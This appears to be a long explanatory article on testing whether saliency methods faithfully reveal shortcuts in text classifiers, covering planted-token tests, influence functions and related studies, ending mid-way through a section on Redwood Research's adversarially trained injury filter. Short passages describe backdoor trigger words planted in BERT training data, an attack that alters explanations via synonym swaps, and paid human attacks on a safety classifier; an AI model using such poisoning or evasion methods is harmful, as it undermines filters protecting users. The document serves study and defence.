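Researchers have tried several indirect ways to evaluate saliency methods when they don't know what a classifier relies on. Some compare saliency scores with the words that people mark as evidence, but this measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Others measure how far the classifier's confidence falls when they remove the top-scoring words, or use a simpler model that imitates the classifier. Bastings and colleagues note that these evaluations have led to conflicting recommendations. They instead plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the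 model has learned it, and then check whether saliency methods point to it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of saliency methods, considers this approach important because it provides a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on, which human annotations alone cannot provide.

### How the test works

Bastings and colleagues used three sets of English texts with two labels each: SST-2, IMDb, and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, of which about 9% are toxic. In each set they planted three kinds of shortcut, one at a time:

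- **Single token.** A made-up token, #0 or #1, gives the label by itself.
- **Token in context.** #0 or #1 gives the label only if another made-up token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token shortcuts imitate real ones like "7 out of 10", where the 7 means little by itself and the order of the words matters. In their blog post, Filippova and Ebert call the ordered tokens "zeroa" and "onea". The sentence "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is labelled negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea". Without "onea", it would keep its original positive label.

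The test has five steps:

1. Copy random texts from the original data, insert the made-up tokens at random positions, and give each text the label that the shortcut dictates, whatever the text says. Add enough of these to make the dataset 20% larger.
2. For the two-token shortcuts, also insert one of the tokens by itself into some of the original texts, leaving their labels unchanged. The model then can't treat every text with a strange token as a special case.
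3. Train one model on the modified data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Run the saliency methods on the model trained with the shortcut and see how high they rank the planted tokens.

The fourth step establishes that the models use the planted tokens, so that the saliency methods can be checked against a known answer. The shortcut sets the labels of these texts without regard to their content, so a model that has learned only the original task should be right half the time. The models trained on the original data scored 50%. Those trained on the modified data scored at least 99.7%, so they must have used the planted tokens. On ordinary test texts, they were on average at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the models trained without shortcuts, so a standard test would have given little sign of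 the problem.

This check is weaker for the token in context. Every text in the special test set contains the context token, so a model that ignored it and followed #0 or #1 would also score 100%. The lone tokens from step 2 should discourage this during training, but the accuracy figures do not prove that the model uses both tokens.

### Scoring the rankings

If a shortcut has k tokens, a faithful method should put them in the top k places. Bastings and colleagues measure this with precision at k:

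precision at k = average over texts of (planted tokens in the top k) / k

Here k is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other shortcuts. Their other measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks one token of an ordered pair first and the other 13th, its precision at 2 for that text is 0.5 and its rank is 13. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2. For single tokens in SST-2, a random ranking had a precision of 0.06 and a mean rank of 11.

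### Results for BERT and the LSTM

The tables show precision at k. Integrated gradients uses the logit and 1,000 steps. Its baseline is the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 copies of each text, with the unknown-word token in place of hidden words.

| BERT (Bastings and colleagues) | Gradient magnitude | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | LIME |
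| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| IMDb, single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDb, token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| IMDb, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
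| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

| LSTM (Bastings and colleagues) | Gradient magnitude | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2, single token | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
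| IMDb, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDb, token in context | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| IMDb, ordered pair | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

For BERT, gradient magnitude was clearly the best method. Its precision was at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings and lowest, at 0.87, for the token-in-context shortcut in IMDb's long reviews. LIME found single tokens about as well but often missed one token of a pair. Filippova and Ebert therefore recommend gradient magnitude for checking whether a BERT classifier has learned simple word patterns.

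For the LSTM, the order largely reverses. Gradient times input found the single token every time, while gradient magnitude had a precision of about 0.5 on every two-token shortcut, as it would if it found one token and missed the other. The mean ranks support this reading. For ordered pairs in SST-2, finding both tokens meant going down to 15th place on average in gradient magnitude's ranking, hardly better than 17th in a random one. The reversal has exceptions, such as IMDb's token in context, where gradient times input had a precision of only 0.35 and a mean rank of 212, compared with 161 for a random ranking.

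Bastings and colleagues hypothesize that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a method that works on one kind of model will work on another. Success on single tokens also doesn't reliably predict success on pairs, as the LSTM results show.

Two methods can have similar precision but very different mean ranks. For BERT on the token-in-context shortcut in IMDb, LIME had a precision of 0.77 and gradient magnitude 0.87, but their mean ranks were 97 and 2. When LIME missed a planted token, it often ranked the token too low for anyone reading down the list to reach it.

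### Small choices with large effects

Each method can be configured in several ways, and some configurations do much worse than the ones in the tables. For BERT on single tokens in SST-2, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.29 with a baseline of zeros, 0.71 with the mask token and 0.79 with padding. The best baseline depended on the type of shortcut. For ordered pairs in the same dataset, precision was only 0.14 with padding but still 0.71 with the mask token.

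Using the probability instead of the logit also hurt integrated gradients on BERT. With the mask baseline, precision on single tokens fell from 0.71 to 0.48 on SST-2 and from 0.70 to 0.28 on the toxicity data.

LIME's precision depends on how many copies of the text it uses and which token replaces the hidden words. For the single-token shortcut in the toxicity data, its precision for BERT was 0.67 with 100 copies and 0.98 with 1,000. For the token-in-context shortcut in SST-2, it was 0.88 with the unknown-word token as the replacement, but 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is because the mask token never appears when BERT trains on the labelled texts, while that training adjusts the unknown-word token.

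For plain gradient scores on BERT, Bastings and colleagues found no difference between using the gradient's magnitude (the L2 norm) and summing the absolute values of its components (the L1 norm). When they averaged the signed components instead, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46 in every setting.

### The dispute over averaging

Bastings and colleagues use this last result to explain why saliency methods did much worse in another study, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. In that study, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) also planted single words in SST-2, adding "dragon" to positive sentences and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of the training examples, and then trained BERT on the result. Gradients ranked the planted word first only 12.1% of the time, and integrated gradients 13.5%. Their own best method, which looks for words that distinguish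 the training texts most similar to the test text from the least similar ones, found the planted word 99.0% of the time.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the gradient's components because they wanted a signed score, which gradient magnitude does not give. But positive and negative components cancel in an average. Suppose the planted word's gradient is (3, −3, 1, −1) and an unimportant word's is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Their magnitudes are about 4.5 and 0.4, but their averages are 0 and 0.2, so averaging ranks the unimportant word first.

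BERT's design may make the problem worse. BERT looks up a token's embedding, adds information about its position, then subtracts the average of the resulting numbers from each of them and rescales them to a standard spread. Adding the same amount to every entry of the embedding therefore has no effect on the model's output. The average of the gradient's components measures the effect of that change, so if researchers take the gradient before the subtraction, the average should be zero for every token, apart from rounding errors.

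If those errors have random signs and are larger where the gradient is larger, they will push the planted token to the top of the ranking in some texts and to the bottom in others. The results of Bastings and colleagues fit this pattern. For single tokens in SST-2, the averaged gradient had a precision of 0.41, far better than chance, but a mean rank of 12, no better than chance.

The same step could explain why gradient times input did so badly on BERT. That score estimates the effect of shrinking an embedding towards zero, but the rescaling cancels most of any change in the embedding's length. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros also shrinks the embedding towards zero, and it had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT settings.

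Averaging is therefore a convincing reason to distrust the 12.1% figure, but does not fully explain it. Bastings and colleagues' averaged gradient found single tokens in SST-2 41% of the time, more than three times as often. There is less reason to expect the two figures to agree if both depend on rounding errors, but nobody has shown that they do.

Averaging is less likely to explain the 13.5%. Standard integrated gradients multiplies the components before adding them up, and averaging the products instead would divide every token's score by the same number, leaving the ranking unchanged. Unless Pezeshkpour and colleagues omitted the multiplication, something else must be the cause. The baseline is one candidate, given how much it affected Bastings and colleagues' results.

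The "dragon" classifier may also have relied less on the planted words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues added "dragon" only to sentences that were already positive, so their classifier could often have reached the right answer from a word like "superb". In such a sentence, a faithful method might correctly rank "superb" first. Bastings and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by assigning labels regardless of the text. They also repeated their test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results. Rescoring the "dragon" classifier with gradient magnitude would show how much of the low figure was due to averaging.

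### Limits of the planted tokens

Bastings and colleagues ran training only once per setting, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The tasks were all in English with two labels, and the models were small by current standards, with 5.4 million parameters in the LSTM and 109 million in BERT. The planted tokens were also unusually easy to find because they were new to the model's vocabulary and predicted the label perfectly, whereas a real cue like "Spielberg" has an ordinary meaning and appears in some unfavourable reviews.

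Precision also does not show whether a method ranks these tokens highly only when they matter. A made-up token might have a large gradient just because it is unusual. The texts that contain one harmless token of a pair would make a good control, because a faithful method should not routinely rank that token first. The concern is greatest for gradient magnitude, which rarely seemed to identify the most influential word in Moon and colleagues' unaltered news texts.

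### Later tests

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) includes a control of this kind and criticises earlier tests for using only extreme shortcuts. Eshuijs and colleagues planted real actors' names in excerpts from IMDb reviews, one actor per label, and trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify the excerpts. They then scored 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the name of the actor they had planted in negative reviews and once with a random name. A good method should give the planted name a higher score than the random one.

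Eshuijs and colleagues compared LIME, integrated gradients and a new method that traces the prediction back through the attention heads most responsible for it. LIME and the new method separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did, in line with most of the BERT results above. The new method also had a larger gap between the average scores for planted and random names, relative to their spread, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. It needs one run of the model instead of LIME's 3,000. However, they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these same planted names, so the comparison favours it. They did not test gradient magnitude.

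*IMBERT* (2023) gives some independent support for gradient magnitude. It describes a defence against attackers who plant trigger words in a model's training data. The defence uses gradient magnitude to locate those words in the inputs to a BERT classifier trained on SST-2. It was good at finding the triggers, but deleting the top-ranked words from every text greatly reduced accuracy on clean texts. Important words in clean texts also have high gradient magnitude, so a high score alone does not identify a planted word.

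A different method did best in *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences by changing words such as "she" and "aunt", then trained BERT to tell the versions apart. Only the changed words differ between versions, so the researchers used them as the ground truth for scoring saliency methods. Integrated gradients consistently did best on BERT, ahead of plain gradients. On a one-layer model trained from scratch, gradient times input did best.

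Wilming and colleagues' results may differ from those of Bastings and colleagues partly because they used a different measure. They calculated the share of the total saliency that fell on the changed words, not whether those words ranked first. If the one changed word in a ten-word sentence scores 3 and the other nine words score 1 each, the method ranks the right word first, for a precision of 1, but gives it only 3/12, or 25%, of the saliency. A method whose scores are never negative, and rarely close to zero, will do badly on this measure even if its ranking is perfect. The answer key is also different, because it records which words are associated with the label in the data, and a classifier may use only some of them.

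Dhayalkar (2026, *Reasoning Stabilization Point*) tracked a planted shortcut during training instead of comparing methods. He trained two small relatives of BERT on SST-2 and a question-answering task. In 80% of the training examples, he added a token that matched the label to the start of the text. After each pass through the data, he measured the share of saliency on that token. This share peaked around the third of five passes, while accuracy on texts without the token remained high. Dhayalkar takes the peak as a sign that the models came to rely on the shortcut. But he measured saliency with gradient times input, the weakest method for BERT in the tests above. Although he used absolute values, which keep a large negative score from sending a token to the bottom of the ranking, his conclusion still depends on the method being faithful.

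No one seems to have fully repeated Bastings and colleagues' protocol on a current large language model. Recent comparisons on larger models use other tests. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tests methods on Llama and Mistral models with up to 70 billion parameters, mainly by keeping a controlled amount of the text and observing the output. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) covers six language models. Its tests include removing the highest-scoring tokens and checking whether those tokens alone are enough to support the model's answer. Such tests show whether the chosen tokens affect the output, but there is no known correct ranking to compare with. They may also favour methods that score tokens by hiding them in a similar way.

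Studies using these other measures disagree about which method to use. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried on language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that integrated gradients' path from an empty baseline takes the model through inputs unlike any real text, where the scores concentrate on the first few tokens regardless of what those tokens are.

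How a model is trained may matter as well as its size. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) replaced words with likely alternatives to test saliency methods on language models that generate text one token at a time. Simple methods worked well on models trained for a particular task, as BERT was in the planted-shortcut tests, but were generally less effective on models trained to follow instructions.

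## Can saliency reveal a cue that nobody suspected?

In the tests with planted shortcuts, researchers knew which tokens the saliency methods should find, but the developer of an ordinary classifier has to discover the cue by reading highlighted texts. If a cue occurs in 1% of texts, someone who reads 50 texts has a 40% chance of seeing it at least once and a 9% chance of seeing it at least twice, the minimum needed to notice a pattern. The developer must then pick it out from the other highlighted words and judge whether it is spurious. Saliency scores don't help with that judgement, because genuine cues also score highly.

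Bastings and colleagues found that saliency methods disagreed about the word "eastwood" in an SST-2 sentence. Gradient magnitude ranked it first, integrated gradients ranked it in the middle, and gradient times input and LIME ranked it last. Tests with planted tokens don't settle which ranking to believe, because gradient magnitude and LIME were both almost perfect at finding single planted tokens in SST-2 with BERT.

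The saliency methods may rank the name differently partly because of how they treat sign. Gradient magnitude can rank a word first when it strongly lowers the score of the predicted label, while a signed method ranks the same word last. Or the name may hardly affect the prediction, and its gradient may be large for some other reason. A developer could check by swapping in other names and rerunning the classifier, but only someone who already suspects the name would try that.

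### Hidden cues in images

The most direct test of unsuspected cues used pictures. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a cue in a single class, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to images the classifier had assigned to other classes and counted how many it reassigned to the class with the cue. They called a classifier spurious if it reassigned more than 85% of the images, and normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every cue.

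They then compared saliency maps, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

- **Known cue.** The spurious classifier's map of an image with the cue, against an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high score is good.
- **Unknown cue.** The spurious and normal classifiers' maps of an image without the cue. A high score is bad, because the map would give no hint of the problem.
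- **False alarm.** The two classifiers' maps of an image with the cue. A high score is bad, because the normal classifier would look spurious.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

| Cue and comparison (Adebayo and colleagues) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
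| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The methods highlighted the tag fairly well but missed the blur even when the researchers knew where to look. False alarms were a serious problem because the methods highlighted the tag whether or not the classifier used it. On dog photographs with a tag, the normal classifier's maps had similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.81 with the tag-only map, close to the spurious classifier's scores of 0.71 to 0.88.

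Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency can confirm a visible cue that someone already suspects, but can't reveal an unsuspected one. Their own figures for unknown cues are less clear, because the two classifiers' maps of clean X-rays were only weakly similar, except with guided backpropagation. But the maps of two normal classifiers trained separately might differ as much, and a developer usually has no second classifier for comparison.

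Their experiment with people is easier to interpret. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants who saw only its predictions gave the spurious classifier a median of 4. Those who also saw explanations, whatever the kind, but had no warning about spurious cues gave it 3. With a warning, the median was still 3 for SmoothGrad. It fell to 2 only for a method that measures reliance on a concept the user has named in advance. So the explanations made participants a little more doubtful, but they clearly rejected the classifier only when they knew what to test for.

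Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a toy example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue comparison, against 1.000 for ideal maps. Cardozo and colleagues instead trained 100 spurious and 100 normal classifiers on pictures of simple shapes, then trained another model to tell from an explanation which kind of classifier had produced it. Given saliency maps from classifiers it had not seen, this model was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the cue, and 84% to 90% of the time when the maps were for clean images of the affected class.

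Saliency maps can carry information about a cue that isn't in the image, but Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see this information. Their detector learned from the maps of 140 classifiers whose reliance on that cue was already known, an advantage no developer has.

Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to text. A rating such as "7/10" is much like the hospital tag, a small visible object in one place. The closest match for the blur is probably writing style, which is spread over the whole text. False alarms are plausible in text too. But the same word recurs in exactly the same form in thousands of texts, so a program can count how often it gets a high saliency score, which is much harder to do with patches of pixels.

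### Confident answers to meaningless fragments

Even a faithful method can give odd results when the model behaves oddly. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest saliency as long as the prediction stays the same. Although this should leave the important words, one question about a short passage, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", was reduced to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

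Feng and colleagues applied the procedure to questions about passages, questions about pictures, and SNLI, where they shortened only the second of the two sentences. The average input shrank to between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People could no longer do the tasks well. Their score on the passage questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on SNLI pairs where the first sentence implies the second fell from 76% to 28%. When people compared these fragments with fragments of the same length made by deleting words at random, they showed little preference on the two text tasks. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis.

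Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, rather than a shortcut, for the model's answer to "did". Training never taught the model to be unsure about fragments, so its answer to one is weak evidence of how it reads a full question. Other evidence suggests that some fragments do contain real cues. When Feng and colleagues gave shortened SNLI sentences to a model of a different design, it made the same prediction as the first model 81.3% of the time, which could happen if both had learned the same pattern from the data. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that pixels from the borders of photographs were enough to both train and test a classifier, so those pixels must carry information about the label even though they look meaningless. A leftover fragment may therefore point to a real cue, but the developer has to check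 it on other texts.

The highlights also shifted as the words disappeared. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, although only one supposedly unimportant word had gone in between. Feng and colleagues reduced these problems by training the models further to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

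The first sum rewards a high probability for the correct label y of each full text x. The second rewards uncertainty, measured by the entropy H, on each fragment x̃, and λ sets the balance between the two sums. Accuracy on full texts hardly changed. The shortened questions about passages grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and people's score on them rose from 32 to 52, compared with 81 on the full questions.

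### Edits that change only the explanation

An attacker can deliberately change a classifier's saliency scores while keeping its predicted label. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that does this. It resembles TextFooler, which instead aims to change the label. The attack ranks words by how much masking each one alters the explanation. It then tries up to 15 synonyms for each word and keeps the one that alters the explanation most without changing the label.

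In one film review, the attack replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The correlation between the integrated-gradients scores before and after the change was 0.18. In a news item the correlation was −0.07, while the classifier's confidence fell from 99% to 97%. Ivankay and colleagues tested six kinds of model on five datasets, and found none clearly more resistant when they used gradients or integrated gradients. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a similar attack on SST-2, IMDb and AG News classifiers.

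Ivankay and colleagues assume that similar texts with the same prediction should have similar explanations, so they infer that the explanations are unfaithful. There are two reasons to doubt this inference. First, the edits don't always preserve meaning. In the news item, the attack changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton". Second, a classifier may respond to "wattage" differently from "power", and a faithful explanation should then change too. Random synonyms also changed the scores less than the attack, which searches for the worst case. But whether or not the explanations are faithful, a developer faces a problem, because a cue that scores high in one text may score low in a close paraphrase.

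### Patterns that highlighting leaves out

Some cues are relations between words, and a list of word scores can't show them because each score belongs to a single word. In natural language inference, the task behind SNLI, a model may learn to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever the two share most of their words. If the first is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the second is "The secretary encouraged the manager", this rule gives the right answer for the wrong reason. A perfectly faithful method might highlight every shared word, and the reader would just see two highlighted sentences.

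Word order raises the same problem, since a score for "not" doesn't show which part of the sentence the model applied it to. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts. Style is hard to spot because the highlights can fall on different words in each text. For example, a toxicity classifier may react to a dialect, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues note of African American English. A reader who saw "yo" in one text and a dropped verb in another might never connect them.

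### Tracing a prediction to its training texts

One alternative is to look for the cue in the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. The influence of training text i on a test prediction is

influence of text i = ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

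Here L is the loss, calculated for the test text using the label the model predicted. The gradients ∇ are with respect to the model's parameters instead of the embeddings, and H holds the second derivatives of the average training loss. Suppose the model has one parameter, the second derivative is 2, and the gradients are 0.4 for the test text and 0.5 for the training text. The influence is then 0.4 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.1. It is positive because lowering the parameter reduces both losses, so learning from the training text made the model more confident in its prediction for the test text.

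The theory behind influence functions requires a simpler loss surface than BERT's, so *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) checked the influence estimates by retraining. Removing the 10% of training texts with the most positive estimated influence on a prediction lowered confidence in that prediction by 6.0 percentage points for sentiment and 11.6 for natural language inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7 points for sentiment and left it almost unchanged for inference. The estimates were evidently informative, at least for a partly frozen BERT model and 10,000 training texts, but computing them was slow, taking about ten minutes per test text.

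Han and colleagues then compared influence with saliency. For sentiment, training texts containing the most salient word tended to have more influence, so the two methods agreed. The methods disagreed for inference, and Han and colleagues suggest that word scores are poorly suited to such tasks. But the saliency method may partly explain the disagreement, because the study used gradient times input, which did badly on BERT even when the cue was a single planted token.

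For the sentence about the manager and the secretary, the most influential training pairs had little to do with offices, but the two sentences in each pair shared many words. To measure this, Han and colleagues plotted each training pair's influence against its word overlap and fitted a curve. The curve's coefficient is large if overlap is high among the most influential pairs. It averaged 0.0033 on test pairs designed with complete overlap, compared with 0.00065 on ordinary pairs.

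This evidence is weaker than it looks. The coefficient was almost the same whether or not the model had followed the overlap rule, at 0.00328 for pairs it labelled as implied and 0.00330 for the others. Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model detected the overlap in both cases. It could also mean that, for test pairs with high overlap, the method simply picks out training pairs that resemble them. Han and colleagues call the pattern necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used the cue. They also had to think of word overlap before they could plot it. Adebayo and colleagues similarly object that influential examples reveal a hospital tag only if someone chooses to inspect an image with a tag.

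### Highlighting the training texts

Reading influential training texts in full is slow, and what they have in common may be a single token. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore retrieve the training texts most relevant to a prediction, use saliency to score the words in them, and list the words that come up most often. This method can reveal a cue that the test text doesn't contain.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 IMDb reviews that all contained a numeric rating and checked whether a number from 1 to 10 was among the five top tokens. It was for 64% of the reviews with plain gradients and 78% with integrated gradients. The 64% figure may be too low because they averaged the gradient's components, which works badly on BERT. The six combined versions ranged from 48% to 99%, and a developer who didn't know the cue would have no obvious way to choose among them.

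A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a method is faithful either. When the researchers reversed the ratings, only 34% of the predictions changed, or 38% with the most extreme ratings. The rating may have influenced the other predictions, but it didn't decide them. A method that lists the rating for 99% of reviews may reflect what is common in the training data as much as what the classifier used for a particular review.

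Pezeshkpour and colleagues found cues that nobody had reported before. In a hate-speech dataset, the classifier associated punctuation such as "!" with one label. In a set of yes-or-no questions, it responded to the form "is X the same as Y". Saliency alone revealed the punctuation cue, but finding the question form required examining the influential training texts. The procedure depends on a good set of difficult test texts, and the researchers describe building one as its biggest challenge. They also recommend editing the texts to confirm any cue the procedure suggests.

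### Adding up saliency over a whole dataset

Ebert and colleagues use the fact that words recur across texts. They score the tokens in each text by gradient magnitude and represent the text as a list with one entry per vocabulary item. The five highest-scoring tokens keep their scores, and all other entries are zero. A standard algorithm then groups texts with similar lists. Two reviews that share only a decisive "3/10" end up close together.

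With a pair of tokens planted in SST-2, one group contained all 227 altered texts and no others. Grouping the texts by BERT's internal summaries worked equally well, so this test was too easy to separate the methods. The methods differed sharply on real reviews. Ebert and colleagues sorted 2,500 IMDb reviews that the classifier had labelled negative into five groups. The top terms of one group were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", and 98% of its reviews contained a numeric rating. With BERT's internal summaries, the highest share in any group was 12%. Simple counts of words and labels also failed, because a "3" by itself occurs in both positive and negative reviews.

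The group contained only half of the reviews with ratings. Most of the other half had no more than one digit among their top five tokens. The saliency method could have failed on these reviews, but the result fits Pezeshkpour and colleagues' finding that most predictions stay the same when the rating is reversed.

The ratings were already known, but the method also found a less expected cue in the Wikipedia toxicity data. A tight group of harmless comments all began with "redirect talk:". Software had generated these comments, which made up about 1% of the data. They are useless for learning what toxic language looks like, but the classifier apparently treated the phrase as a strong sign that a comment was harmless. Someone reading 50 highlighted comments would probably have missed the pattern.

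The same lists can help to explain individual errors. The classifier labelled "dogs pee more than they poo" as toxic, and the training comments with the most similar lists included several insults containing "pee". Ebert and colleagues used this method to find plausible reasons for 22 of 28 puzzling errors. A representation based on word and label counts gave plausible reasons for 20, and they warn that the difference may not be significant. The lists also ignore word order, text length and position, so the method has most of the same limitations as highlighting.

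### Searching for rules automatically

A person still has to look at each group and decide whether its words are spurious. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, try to automate that decision with a second dataset from a different source. Their program masks the words of a text one by one, starting with those that have the lowest integrated-gradients scores, and stops when the label changes. The words left just before the change become a candidate rule, such as "texts containing 'never' are contradictions". The program then calculates three quantities:

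- generality = the share of texts in the second dataset containing the words to which the classifier gives the rule's label
- accuracy = among texts in the original dataset that contain the words and get that label, the share that deserve it
- change in F1 = F1 on texts in the second dataset containing the words − F1 on the whole second dataset

The program reports a shortcut if generality is above 50%, accuracy is above 70% and F1 falls by more than 5 points. F1 combines the errors of missing a label and applying it wrongly. The thresholds put the usual definition of a shortcut into numbers. They also filter out meaningless fragments, since the words must go with the same prediction in many other texts.

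For an inference model, the program recovered a known link between "not" and contradiction, where F1 fell by 55.6 points. It also found two rules that Haraguchi and colleagues describe as previously unknown. Both predict "neutral" (the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second). One depends on the word "soon" and the other on "is" with "always".

The evidence for the new rules is weak. F1 fell by 6.5 and 5.2 points, barely past the threshold, and the program accepts rules that occur in as few as 100 texts of the second dataset. With so few texts, a fall of 5 points could easily be chance. The calculation also doesn't show that "soon" causes the prediction, since the classifier may be responding to something else in the same sentences. Replacing the word would be a simple way to test this.

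For sentiment, most of the rules involved words such as "worst", "poor" and "excellent". These are genuine cues, but the program includes them by design because one such word may not be enough to decide the label. In the second dataset, which consisted of Amazon reviews, neutral reviews often mix praise and complaints, so a classifier that relies on a single strong word will get many of them wrong. The program can detect this overreliance but cannot distinguish it from reliance on a spurious word. It also finds only rules about particular words. Haraguchi and colleagues leave large language models and patterns such as word overlap to future work.

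## What did saliency-guided edits reveal about a filter for violent text?

In 2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to build a text classifier that would almost never miss an injury in a story. The group paid people to attack the classifier using a tool that combined saliency highlighting with suggested edits, then retrained it on the texts that had fooled it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. People checked whether the edited texts still deserved their original labels, which programs like TextFooler can't reliably do.

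### A filter for injuries

The classifier filtered the output of a story generator, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on fan fiction. Given three sentences of a story, the generator generated a fourth. The classifier scored each new sentence for injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a cutoff. Injury stood in for the catastrophic errors that Redwood worries about in more powerful systems.

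A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a blog post about the project, the guidelines for labellers ran to eight pages and excluded injuries to zombies but not to vampires.

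Ziegler and colleagues used a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters, almost three times as many as the BERT model in the planted-shortcut tests. They first trained it on 166,210 excerpts, of which 10% were injurious. Injuries are rarer than that in fan fiction, so the team used word-based rules to find promising scenes. One rule picked out sentences that contained "sliced" and a word for a weapon, but no word for food. The generator then wrote a new last sentence for each scene. People labelled the results, but the rules probably still made weapons and fights more common in the training data than injuries in quiet settings.

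The team set a very strict cutoff of about 0.2%. The classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the generator could try again, and raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. On 100,033 random excerpts, the first version of the classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries. A score of 0.2% doesn't mean a 0.2% chance of injury. The project's 2021 announcement, *Redwood Research's current project*, called an early version "extremely uncalibrated" and noted that a score of 10% corresponded to a much lower chance of injury.

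### The editing tool

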